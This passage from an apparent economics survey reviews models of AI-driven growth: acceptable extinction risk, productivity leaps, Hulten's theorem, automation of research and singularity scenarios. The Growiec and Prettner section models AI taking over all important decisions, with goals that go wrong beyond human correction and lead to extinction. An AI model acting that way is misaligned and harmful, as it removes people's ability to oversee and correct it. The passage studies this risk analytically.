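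The benefit of longer lives has no such limit. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which justifies accepting a risk of disaster of more than one in four. With infinite consumption and φ at 2, lowering the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent if AI halves the death rate, but reduces it from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not. The case for taking large risks therefore depends mainly on medical progress that Jones assumes and does not model.

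### Growiec and Prettner on delayed extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add the possibility that disaster comes later. In their model, very fast growth requires AI to take over all important decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold back the economy. Extinction can follow in two ways. The AI's goals may conflict with human well-being from the start, or they may match it at first and go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct. The overall risk is

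p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where p₁ is the chance that such AI arrives, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that its goals are wrong from the start and p₄ that they later go wrong beyond correction. If each is 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. There is no evidence for any particular values, so Growiec and Prettner ask instead how much risk would be acceptable.

In their main case, φ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3 percent, and AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year. An ideal planner would accept

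- an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent,
- or, with an immediate risk of 0.003 percent, a chance of at most 1.2 percent that the AI's goals go wrong and cause extinction after 50 years,
- or certain extinction, if it comes no sooner than 196 years after the takeover.

They also try a hazard that starts near zero and rises as consumption grows, for example because pollution or dangerous technologies build up. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts AI in the main case. If the hazard levels off, the planner accepts AI only if the ceiling is no higher than about 0.009 percent a year.

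These limits are far stricter than Jones's. With φ at 2, Growiec and Prettner accept an immediate risk of only about 0.001 percent, while Jones accepts 4.9 percent in exchange for slower growth. The difference comes almost entirely from how good they assume life is today. They set well-being to zero both at death and at a minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. That number looks like annual consumption in dollars, in which case the minimum would be one dollar a year and the model would treat life on anything more as worth living.

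The next table shows what this implies for the value of life, along with the acceptable immediate risk recalculated using Jones's value of six years of consumption.

| φ | Acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

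A single normalisation changes the acceptable risk in the main case by a factor of more than 50. The last column seems more credible, because people in rich countries do not act as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption. That column still depends on Jones's figure, which comes from how people trade money against small risks to their own lives.

Growiec and Prettner's other main conclusion holds up much better. With φ at 1, they find that if AI is coming anyway, society should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still 80 percent. By contrast, they cite an estimate that only around $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

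Both AI models cover only extinction or complete survival. They also take growth as given, so nobody in them saves more or less because of the risk. Jones's planner would treat the certain death of 10 percent of people as equal to a 10 percent chance of extinction, because each person faces the same risk of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risks. One reason is that a population can recover from losing a tenth of its members, while extinction also prevents all later lives. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives those lives full weight by using a discount rate of zero in its main case. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a life 200 years from now is worth about 0.25 percent as much as a life today.

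## What does a one-off leap in technology do to output and growth?

The extinction models in the last section take faster growth from AI as given, but the Solow model can calculate it. Suppose that a general AI tool makes every firm 20 percent more productive overnight and then never improves. TFP jumps by 20 percent and afterwards grows at its old rate. With the capital exponent a at one third,

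output at once = 1.2 × its old path

output in the long run = 1.2^(1/(1−a)) = 1.31 × its old path

Output rises at first without any new machines. It then rises further because people save 24 percent of a larger output, so capital gradually catches up with the better technology. Wages rise by 20 percent at once and by 31 percent in the end. The return on capital, after depreciation, jumps from 6.1 to 8.3 percent a year and then gradually falls back. A sudden population loss is the reverse case, because it leaves survivors with more capital than they need.

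Growth is 20 percentage points above trend in the year of the leap, about half a point above the next year and 0.3 points above after ten years. If TFP doubles, output follows the same pattern. It doubles, grows about 2.5 points faster than trend in the following year, and ends up at 2.8 times its old path. The model's equations still work for a leap of any size, which permanently raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

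### Slow adoption

Firms rarely adopt a new tool overnight. If they adopt this one evenly over 20 years, the same 20 percent gain adds 0.9 points a year to growth before capital responds. The table compares the two cases.

| Years after the tool appears | Output above old path, adopted at once | Output above old path, adopted over 20 years | Extra growth, adopted at once | Extra growth, adopted over 20 years |
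|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +21% | +1% | 0.5 points | 0.9 points |
| 10 | +25% | +11% | 0.3 points | 1.1 points |
| 20 | +28% | +24% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |
| 30 | +29% | +27% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Long run | +31% | +31% | 0 | 0 |

Slow adoption spreads the gain from a leap in capability over two decades of slightly faster growth, though output eventually reaches the same level as with immediate adoption. The faster growth would be hard to notice because, in Welch's model of world income, growth in a single year typically differs from trend by 1.7 percentage points. Even an economist who knew the old trend exactly would need about twelve years to distinguish one extra percentage point of growth from chance.

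Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which concentrates the extra growth in the middle years. If the share of output made with the tool rises from 10 to 90 percent in ten years, TFP growth peaks at 2 percentage points above trend. If the same rise takes five years, it peaks at 4 points above trend.

Electricity took much longer to raise productivity, with the gains arriving about thirty years after the invention, according to Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024). Early factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, where one long shaft drove every machine and similar machines had to stand side by side. Owners could not arrange machines in the order of the work until small electric motors gave each machine its own power. This new arrangement led to the assembly line.

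Aghion and Bunel apply the same lag to AI, counting from the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, and conclude that the gains are due in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s, so the comparison is weak evidence of when they will arrive.

They also use past technology waves to estimate the size of the gain. Growth in output per hour rose from 1.8 to 3.1 percent a year in Europe during the electricity wave of the 1920s, and from 1.4 to 2.2 percent in the United States during the computer wave around 2000. If AI matches one of these waves, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade. This estimate assumes that the technology caused the whole acceleration, but other events may have contributed. After the waves, growth fell below its starting rate, to 1.4 percent in Europe and 1.0 percent in the United States.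 A one-off gain in technology can't explain that, but the Great Depression and the 2008 financial crisis probably can.

Surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares a Census Bureau survey, in which about 9 percent of US firms used AI, with a McKinsey survey that put the figure at 72 percent. The Census Bureau asked a representative sample about AI in producing goods or services, while McKinsey asked mostly large companies about AI in any part of the business. The Census figure had reached a quarter by December 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. AI spreads faster than electric motors did because most firms already own the computers. Reorganising work around AI takes longer, and neither survey measures it.

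### From cost savings to the whole economy

The 20 percent gain was an assumption. Economists who try to estimate the real figure mostly rely on Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978:

gain in TFP = productivity gain in one activity × sales of that activity / GDP

In the United States, electricity producers and Walmart each have sales worth roughly 3 percent of GDP. If either became 10 percent more productive, TFP would rise by 0.3 percent, regardless of how complicated the supply chains are or how easily customers can switch to something else.

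David Baqaee explains why in an essay for the EconomicDynamics Research Agenda (2021). In a competitive economy, firms pay for each input what a little more of it would add to output, so spending on an input measures its importance. Competition also puts workers and machines where they are most useful, so moving a few elsewhere leaves GDP unchanged. Economists can therefore ignore how the economy rearranges itself after a small shock.

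For AI, the theorem gives the TFP gain as the cost saving multiplied by the share of spending it applies to. In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu used this formula to estimate a gain of less than 1 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own numbers and got a gain ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two calculations.

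| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value added in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years (product of the four) | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Different estimates of exposure account for almost half of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of which tasks language models can speed up considerably, and Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Global Impact of AI* that the second method counts a job as highly exposed if its score is above the median. About half of all occupations will score above the median however capable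 AI is, so 60 percent is a poor estimate of how much work AI can do.

Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper. The same study projects that the share would reach about 50 percent in ten years if costs fell by roughly 20 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they halved every year.

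The estimates of cost savings come from a few early experiments. Acemoglu averaged the gains for customer service staff and writers. Aghion and Bunel added programmers, who worked 56 percent faster with an AI assistant, and used a later, larger estimate for customer service. With Acemoglu's exposure estimate and Aghion and Bunel's other three inputs, TFP would rise by 2.3 percent over ten years. Even that may be too low, because language models have improved a great deal since 2023 and can now speed up more tasks.

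Other estimates lie mostly between the two. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* models many industries that buy from each other and estimates 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains separately for 65 US industries and find an aggregate gain of up to 0.9 points a year. None of these figures is a sudden leap, since even Aghion and Bunel's highest combination of inputs gives 1.24 points a year.

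### Why the rule fails for large leaps

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Aghion and Bunel treat a 40 percent increase in a worker's output as a 40 percent saving in labour costs, but the labour cost of each task falls by only 29 percent. Using 29 percent would lower their estimate from 6.8 to 4.9 percent. For a 1 percent improvement, the two methods would give almost the same result.

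A larger problem is that a task's share of spending changes as the task gets cheaper. Suppose AI improves tasks that make up 20 percent of all spending. The table shows how much total output rises, depending on how easily other tasks can replace the improved tasks and whether workers can move between tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Tasks become 10% more productive | Tasks become 10 times as productive, workers stay put | Tasks become 10 times as productive, workers move freely |
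|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.9% | +22% | +34% |
| 1 | +1.9% | +58% | +58% |
| 2 | +2.0% | +105% | +180% |

For the small improvement, Hulten's theorem gives an output gain of 2 percent, which is right in every row. For the large one, the gain ranges from 22 to 180 percent, and we can't work out which figure applies from the share of spending alone. At an elasticity of 0.5, the improved tasks become so cheap that people spend little on them, and the other tasks limit output. At an elasticity of 2, people shift their spending toward the improved tasks.

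Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended the theorem to large changes. They showed that whether it overstates or understates the effect depends on how sales shares move. If oil becomes scarce, its share of spending rises sharply, so a large loss does more harm than the theorem implies. Allowing for this almost tripled the estimated damage to world output from the oil shocks of the 1970s. If Walmart became less productive, shoppers would go elsewhere and its share would fall, so the theorem would overstate the damage.

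In Baqaee and Farhi's model of the US economy, these effects amplify bad shocks and weaken good ones. The same mechanism slowed long-run growth. As industries improved quickly, their products became cheaper and their share of total spending fell, while slow-growing industries that the economy could not do without took up a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it reduced total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

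As AI spreads, economists can track the share of spending that goes to tasks AI does well. If that share keeps falling, each further improvement will add less to output. Filippucci and colleagues also note that uneven gains across industries could limit overall growth in this way.

The theorem can fail even for small changes if competition is weak. When firms charge well above their costs, they sell too little, and output rises if workers and capital move to them. Baqaee reports that about half of US TFP growth between 1997 and 2014 came from better allocation of resources across firms, mainly the expansion of these high-markup firms. AI could therefore raise TFP by more than the theorem implies if it helps them expand. Aghion and Bunel worry about the opposite effect, because the large technology companies already control the data and computing power behind AI and could use them to keep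 out innovative rivals.

The formula also misses anything that nobody buys yet. A drug that AI will discover in five years has no sales today, so its share of spending is zero. Aghion and Bunel accept that their estimate leaves out AI's help in producing new ideas.

### Light bulbs, dynamos and microscopes

New ideas could also make the gains from AI outlast its adoption. Baily and colleagues compare AI with three older inventions.

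The light bulb made work safer and easier to see, and productivity grew faster while workplaces adopted it. Once every workplace had electric light, the extra growth stopped. The 20 percent leap in the Solow example also raises growth only temporarily.

The electric dynamo is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, leads to many further inventions and keeps improving. Each further invention gives a one-off boost to TFP, like the light bulb but smaller. Suppose that each raises TFP by 5 percent over ten years and a new one starts every five years. Two are always raising TFP at the same time, and together they add about 1 percentage point a year to growth. The boost lasts as long as new inventions keep coming, and ends ten years after the last one starts.

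Baily and colleagues write that inventions that improve research itself, such as the microscope, bring a sustained increase in productivity growth. Whether the increase is permanent depends on the growth model. In the idea equation from the first section, it fades, but it can do so very slowly. If AI doubles every researcher's productivity while research effort grows by 1 percent a year and β is 3, half of the extra growth remains after about 40 years. A forecast to 2050 would therefore look much the same whether or not the effect was permanent.

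Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo, which kept improving and led to further inventions, and the microscope, which made research more productive. The clearest evidence is for continual improvement, as the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. The evidence for further inventions consists mostly of examples, such as programming assistants and software that writes up doctors' notes. Lasting gains are therefore plausible, but their size is unknown. A modeller who treats AI as a one-off improvement, like the light bulb, will probably underestimate its effect after the first decade or two.

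These comparisons leave out automation that removes labour as a bottleneck altogether. Such automation can change long-run growth, and the next section covers it.

### Why productivity may fall first

After a large leap in technology, measured productivity may dip before it rises, a pattern that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology have to retrain staff, reorganise work and write new software. Much of this is investment, but national accounts record most of it as a cost.

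Suppose firms gradually move 3 percent of their workers and equipment into redesigning work around AI over three years. Statisticians count these workers and machines as inputs but don't count most of what they create. Measured TFP growth is then about 1 percentage point a year too low during that period, enough to hide the 0.9 points from the adoption example. The error later reverses because the redesigned firms produce more, and all of the extra output looks like TFP growth since the accounts never recorded the redesign as capital.

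Economists at BNP Paribas, a French bank, expect AI to follow such a curve. Recent US figures are consistent with this, but equally consistent with AI having had hardly any effect. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026), TFP grew by 1.11 percent a year between the release of ChatGPT and the end of 2025, compared with a historical average of 1.23 percent. In the last four quarters of that period it grew by only 0.32 percent. The evidence for a J-curve would be better if direct measures of firms' spending on reorganising showed that the firms that spent most later grew unusually fast.

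### When people see the leap coming

News of a coming leap has no effect in the Solow model, where the saving rate is fixed. Economists at the St. Louis Fed studied such news in a model of the US economy where households and firms plan ahead, prices and wages adjust slowly, and a central bank sets interest rates. In their experiment, everyone learns that TFP will be substantially higher in four quarters.

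News of a coming leap in technology makes households feel richer, so they spend more right away, and firms invest a little more to prepare. Because prices adjust slowly, firms meet much of this demand by producing more, though they also raise prices. The news therefore acts like a surge in demand, raising growth and inflation before the technology improves. If prices adjusted instantly, output could hardly rise before productivity did, and most of the extra consumption would have to come out of investment.

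What happens next depends on whether the technology arrives and on how the central bank responds.

| | Before the gains are due | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gains arrive, central bank raises rates at first | Growth and inflation rise | Inflation falls back toward 2% and rates can come down |
| Gains arrive, central bank holds rates | Growth and inflation rise much more | Inflation stays above target |
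| Gains never arrive | Same as in the first case | Growth and investment drop sharply, and inflation stays high |

Holding interest rates steady causes problems even when optimism about productivity proves right. Higher productivity makes investment more profitable, which raises the interest rate needed to keep inflation stable. An unchanged rate therefore stimulates the economy more and more.

The failed boom matters most for forecasters because output, investment and inflation follow the same path in the first year whether or not the leap is real. A boom in spending is therefore no evidence that productivity gains will follow. The model treats TFP as exogenous, so it leaves out an effect that the St. Louis Fed economists point out: higher interest rates could slow investment in AI and delay the productivity gains.

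### A global model with a gradual AI shock

Cerutti and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) used a larger model of the same general type to study AI's effects around the world. It divides the world into regions with three sectors each, one of which contains the tradable industries most exposed to AI, such as finance and software. They set the productivity gain in each region with the formula

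regional gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness, relative to the benchmark country) × access to AI

Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. It is 0.77 for the United States and 0.35 for low-income countries.

The gains build up over ten years, and three quarters of them arrive in the first five.

| | World TFP after 5 years | World TFP after 10 years | World GDP after 5 years | World GDP after 10 years |
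|---|---|---|---|---|
| High case | +1.8% | +2.4% | +2.4% | nearly +4% |
| Low case | +0.6% | +0.8% | +0.8% | +1.3% |

In the Solow example, the high case's TFP path would raise output by only about 2.7 percent after ten years. The IMF model gives a larger increase, partly because firms foresee the gains and invest earlier. Inflation rises modestly at first and later falls, as in the St. Louis Fed's successful case. Cerutti and colleagues note that, in related research, AI may lower inflation from the start if households and firms don't foresee the gains.

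In the high case, GDP after ten years is up by about 5.5 percent in the United States but only 2.7 percent in low-income countries. If restrictions on chips and data halve the productivity gains in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, their GDP ends about 1 percentage point lower than in the high case.

Cerutti and colleagues' model has no unemployment and leaves out any initial dip in productivity, which would delay the gains. Their fastest scenario adds less than 0.4 percentage points a year to world TFP growth. A modeller could enter the whole gain in a single year, but capital would take time to catch up because firms in the model face costs when they change investment quickly. Those costs would matter much more for a leap of 20 percent than for a gradual gain of 2.4 percent.

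## When does a leap become lasting faster growth, and what then fails in the model?

A one-off gain in TFP raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because extra capital adds less and less output without more workers to use it. AI could remove this limit by doing all production work. It could also do the research, so that better technology leads to still better technology.

### When machines can do all the work

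If machines can do everything workers do, output is

Y = BK + wL

where B is the yearly output of one unit of capital and w is the output of one worker. As capital builds up, machines come to produce nearly everything, and

growth rate of output → sB − d

with s and d the saving and depreciation rates, as before. Neither population nor technology has to grow.

Growth can last even if machines are imperfect substitutes for workers. In the flexible production function from the first section, Y = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), adding capital lowers output per unit of capital toward zero if the elasticity of substitution is one or less. If the elasticity is above one, output per unit of capital never falls below (½)^(1/p), and growth lasts as long as saving out of that minimum more than replaces the capital that wears out.

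Machines that replaced workers perfectly could still fail to meet this last requirement. In the Solow example with a at one third, an extra dollar of capital adds 11 cents a year to output. People would reinvest 2.7 of those cents while 5 cents' worth of the capital wore out, so machines that added no more per dollar than capital does now could not keep growth going. They would need to produce 21 cents a year per dollar just to replace themselves, and $1.46 for growth of 30 percent a year. At $1.46, a machine would produce output worth its cost in about eight months, compared with nine years today.

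If people saved more, the same growth rate would require less output per dollar of capital. Trammell and Korinek point out that automation can shift income from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. If people saved half of output, 70 cents of output per dollar of capital would be enough for 30 percent growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put a similar condition in terms of the price of an AI worker. In their model, people invest in ordinary capital and in AI systems that each do one person's work, while technology stands still. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

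cost of an AI worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

which is $19,500 at a saving rate of 24 percent. They estimate the actual cost at about $15,000, from hardware prices at the time and a best guess that the brain performs 10^15 calculations per second.

That margin is thin for such an uncertain number. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, cites estimates for the brain from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's model would be about 7 percent before depreciation. Their cost estimate covers only computing and electricity, but many jobs also need a robot body. On the other hand, they hold hardware prices constant, although computing keeps getting cheaper.

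Growth can change even if machines don't get cheaper. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots can do all work but at first cost too much to be worth building. Wages rise as the economy grows, until robots become profitable. With a at one third, this happens once a robot costs less than twice the capital stock per worker. Using Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States, $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, the threshold is about $850,000. A robot costing $1.7 million would become profitable after another 35 years of 2 percent growth. The economy then switches to a different kind of growth, although none of the model's inputs has jumped.

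Natural resources could hold this growth back, since nobody can build more land. They receive less than 5 percent of income today. If that share stays at 5 percent under full automation, Trammell and Korinek's formula for long-run growth is

growth of output = TFP growth / 0.05

so TFP growth of 1 percent a year eventually supports output growth of 20 percent. But "eventually" is a long time. If the economy starts from today's ratio of output to capital and people save 24 percent, growth is about 7 percent after 50 years and 11 percent after 100. If nothing can replace scarce resources, growth eventually depends on using them better. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is far off, partly because people use energy at less than a five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the earth.

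### When machines do the research

In the idea equation, A grows at the rate R^λ / A^β. If machines become the researchers, research effort R rises with the capital stock, which itself rises with A. Suppose that population is constant and production still needs workers. Then

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β)

If λ is smaller than β, the difficulty of finding ideas rises faster than the number of machine researchers, and the boost fades. If the two are equal, growth stays constant. If λ is larger, growth accelerates.

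For the US economy as a whole, λ/β is about one third, so the boost fades. With the population growing by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run growth in A only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent. But the fading can take decades. If λ is 1, β is 3, population is constant, and automation multiplies research effort by ten, technology growth rises from 1 to 10 percent a year. It falls to 3.3 percent after ten years but doesn't return to 1 percent for 45 years. By then technology is twice as advanced as it would have been.

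A tenfold rise is plausible. Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has doubled roughly every ten months, and at that pace it grows tenfold in under three years.

Individual fields can also differ greatly from the average for the whole economy. λ/β is about 5 in semiconductors and probably above 1 in AI software, the fields that determine how many virtual researchers the world can run. These estimates may be too high because they assume that each field's progress comes only from its own researchers, and leave out discoveries made elsewhere.

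In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years.

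The same reinforcement appears in simpler models with a single kind of technology. If machines do all the research and production follows Cobb-Douglas, growth accelerates when

λ/β + capital's exponent in production > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu set λ/β at 0.32, so the exponent must exceed 0.68, about twice its present value. In this model, automating research allows growth to take off with less automation of production.

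All of this assumes that more researchers can usefully work at once. Economists can estimate the ratio λ/β from past growth but can't easily tell whether both numbers are high or both are low. A thousand times as many researchers would make technology grow a thousand times as fast if λ is 1, but only about twice as fast if λ is 0.1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which is whether algorithms have improved faster than research inputs have grown. Passing that test shows an acceleration is possible in the long run, but a low λ could still delay it for a long time.

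Large AI systems may coordinate better than crowds of people, which would raise λ. But they may have to wait for experiments, or for data that only a larger economy can generate. Firms also have little reason to pay for research if improvements come too quickly, because a firm profits from an invention only until somebody improves on it.

### Infinite output in finite time

The simplest model of acceleration starts with growth of 2 percent a year and lets the growth rate rise with output:

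growth rate = 0.02 × Y^e

Y starts at 1, and e measures the strength of the feedback. A negative e gives a fading boost and an e of zero gives steady growth. If e is positive, the solution is

Y = (1 − 0.02et)^(−1/e)

where t is the number of years. The expression in brackets reaches zero after 1/(0.02e) years, and output becomes infinite. This takes 100 years if e is 0.5 and 50 years if e is 1.

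| Year | Growth, e = 1 | Output, e = 1 | Growth, e = 0.5 | Output, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 25 | 4% | 2 | 2.7% | 1.8 |
| 40 | 10% | 5 | 3.3% | 2.8 |
| 45 | 20% | 10 | 3.6% | 3.3 |
| 50 | infinite | infinite | 4% | 4 |
| 90 | – | – | 20% | 100 |
| 100 | – | – | infinite | infinite |

When e is 1, every doubling of output also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first takes 25 years, the second 12.5, the third 6.25, and so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

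Kendiukhov applies this arithmetic to AI alone. Computer chips double in speed every 18 months, a growth rate of 46 percent a year, and he supposes that the human brain is 100 times as powerful as the machines of 2020. Machines then catch up after ten years. Once they start designing their own successors, with e at 1, the model reaches infinity 1/0.46 = 2.2 years later. A tenfold error in the comparison with the brain shifts the date by five years. The feedback matters more. If e were 0.1, the last stage would take 22 years instead of 2.2. Kendiukhov presents the numbers as an illustration, and e cannot be inferred from past chip speeds.

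Growth can also accelerate forever without output becoming infinite at any date. For example, a growth rate that starts at 2 percent a year and doubles every 25 years reaches 32 percent after a century. Trammell and Korinek, following earlier work by Aghion and colleagues, call this a "Type I growth explosion" and infinite output in finite time a "Type II" explosion. For most practical purposes, how soon growth reaches 30 percent matters more than which type of explosion it is.

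A computer model can fail to show the singularity. If a modeller sets e to 1 in the equation but updates the growth rate only every five years, the length of a time step in DICE, the model's output in year 50 is 8.6 times its starting level, when it should be infinite. No error message appears, and the results look like ordinary fast growth.

### Weak links

Skeptics of these forecasts mostly doubt that machines will take over enough of the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, argue that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

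Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how strong this limit could be. Suppose AI performs some tasks in unlimited quantities and everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − these tasks' share of GDP))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table applies their formula to software, to cognitive work that makes up a third of GDP, and to nearly the whole economy.

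| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.9% | +2% | +6% | unlimited |
| Cognitive work, 33% of GDP | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times | unlimited |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times | unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, so even unlimited cognitive work raises output by less than a fifth. That estimate ignores replaced workers moving to other tasks. If half of all workers did cognitive work and they all moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labour available there, output would rise by 48 percent. Moving would take time, and not every worker would be good at the new tasks, but the formula understates the gain for an economy that has time to adjust.

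In Jones and Tonetti's full model, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including the research that produces new ideas. If machines keep improving at the rate seen in US business since 1950, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2 percent, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people must always do some of the tasks, however, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

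The slow forecast is closer to an explosion than it looks. Long-run growth in the model is

Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, at 1 percent, and Φ is the total strength of the feedback. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 for US business, which implies that growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year. A value of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and any value of 1 or more gives an explosion. The past can't determine Φ that precisely. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call "heroic". They infer that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's automation rate is twice the true one, this minimum drops to 0.1 points.

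### How fast the remaining human tasks disappear

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. But a low elasticity doesn't settle the matter by itself. In task models like Jones and Tonetti's, if machines take over a share x of the remaining human tasks each year and investment keeps pace,

growth of output per worker ≈ x / (1 − σ)

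With σ at 0.3, automating 1.4 percent of the remaining tasks a year produces growth of 2 percent. Growth of 30 percent would require automating 21 percent of the remaining tasks a year, halving their number every 3.3 years. Weak links therefore slow growth a great deal at the historical pace of automation, which Jones and Tonetti put at 1.7 percent a year, but much less when automation is faster. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

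Bayesian Investor makes a related objection in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expecting automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume. The paper cites 13 percent growth by 2040 as their fastest scenario and predicts at least 30 percent instead.

The sceptics' best reply is that some tasks may never be automated. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, religious services and human oversight of AI, where customers may want a person. If such tasks made up 5 percent of GDP and σ were 0.3, output could rise at most 3.6-fold without other improvements. New kinds of work are a weaker obstacle. As Trammell and Korinek point out, people have a limited set of abilities, so machines that matched every human ability could do the new tasks too.

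Firms may also be slow to adopt machines that already exist. When Erdil and Besiroglu added delays of a few years to investment in AI workers, their model's growth rate fell only slightly. Delays of several decades, like those with electricity, would matter more. Rinehart (2024) therefore goes too far in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* by objecting that explosive growth requires frictionless adoption, with no waiting for data centre permits or for businesses to reorganise. Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than adoption delays, though they doubt that countries could keep up the global coordination needed to hold AI back.

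### Looking for early signs

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested whether growth had begun to accelerate. In one simulation, technology makes capital 10 percent more effective each year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital is 1.25. Capital's share of income rises slowly and growth accelerates, although innovation never speeds up. Economists could look for these changes in real data, and according to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the best estimates contradicted four of Nordhaus's six predictions.

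Trammell and Korinek report that an update to 2025 did not change his conclusions. Labour and capital still complement each other, growth is not rising, and computers' share of the capital stock is not rising rapidly. This is good evidence that machines had not begun to replace labour throughout production by 2025.

It is much weaker evidence about automated research, which could change the economy with little warning. In the singularity example with e at 1, growth is still only 4 percent halfway to the date when it becomes infinite. Jones also argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so on his view the data should look ordinary for a long time even if an explosion is coming.

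### Balanced growth and the labour share

Erdil and Besiroglu give widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100 about even odds, but warn that the models have never been tested under such conditions. Some of the equations stop working long before output becomes infinite.

The balanced growth path is the first part of the model to fail. It requires the ratio of capital to output to settle at s / (growth rate of output + d), which is 3 in the Solow example but would be 0.7 at 30 percent growth. If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio never settles. This rules out models that assume the economy returns to balanced growth or that solve their equations around such a path.

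A constant labour share fails at about the same time. When machines can do all the work, the share is

wL / (BK + wL)

Suppose workers start with two thirds of income and capital income then grows by 30 percent a year. The labour share falls to 13 percent after ten years and 1 percent after twenty, even if nobody's wage falls. Cobb-Douglas cannot produce this fall because it fixes the labour share at 1 − a. Trammell and Korinek find one exception, in which machines can build more machines by themselves but the production of consumer goods still follows Cobb-Douglas. Growth can then be fast while workers keep their share of the income from consumer goods.

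### Adding up well-being

Models with a planner add up discounted well-being over all future years:

sum of e^(−ρt) × c^(1−φ) / (1−φ)

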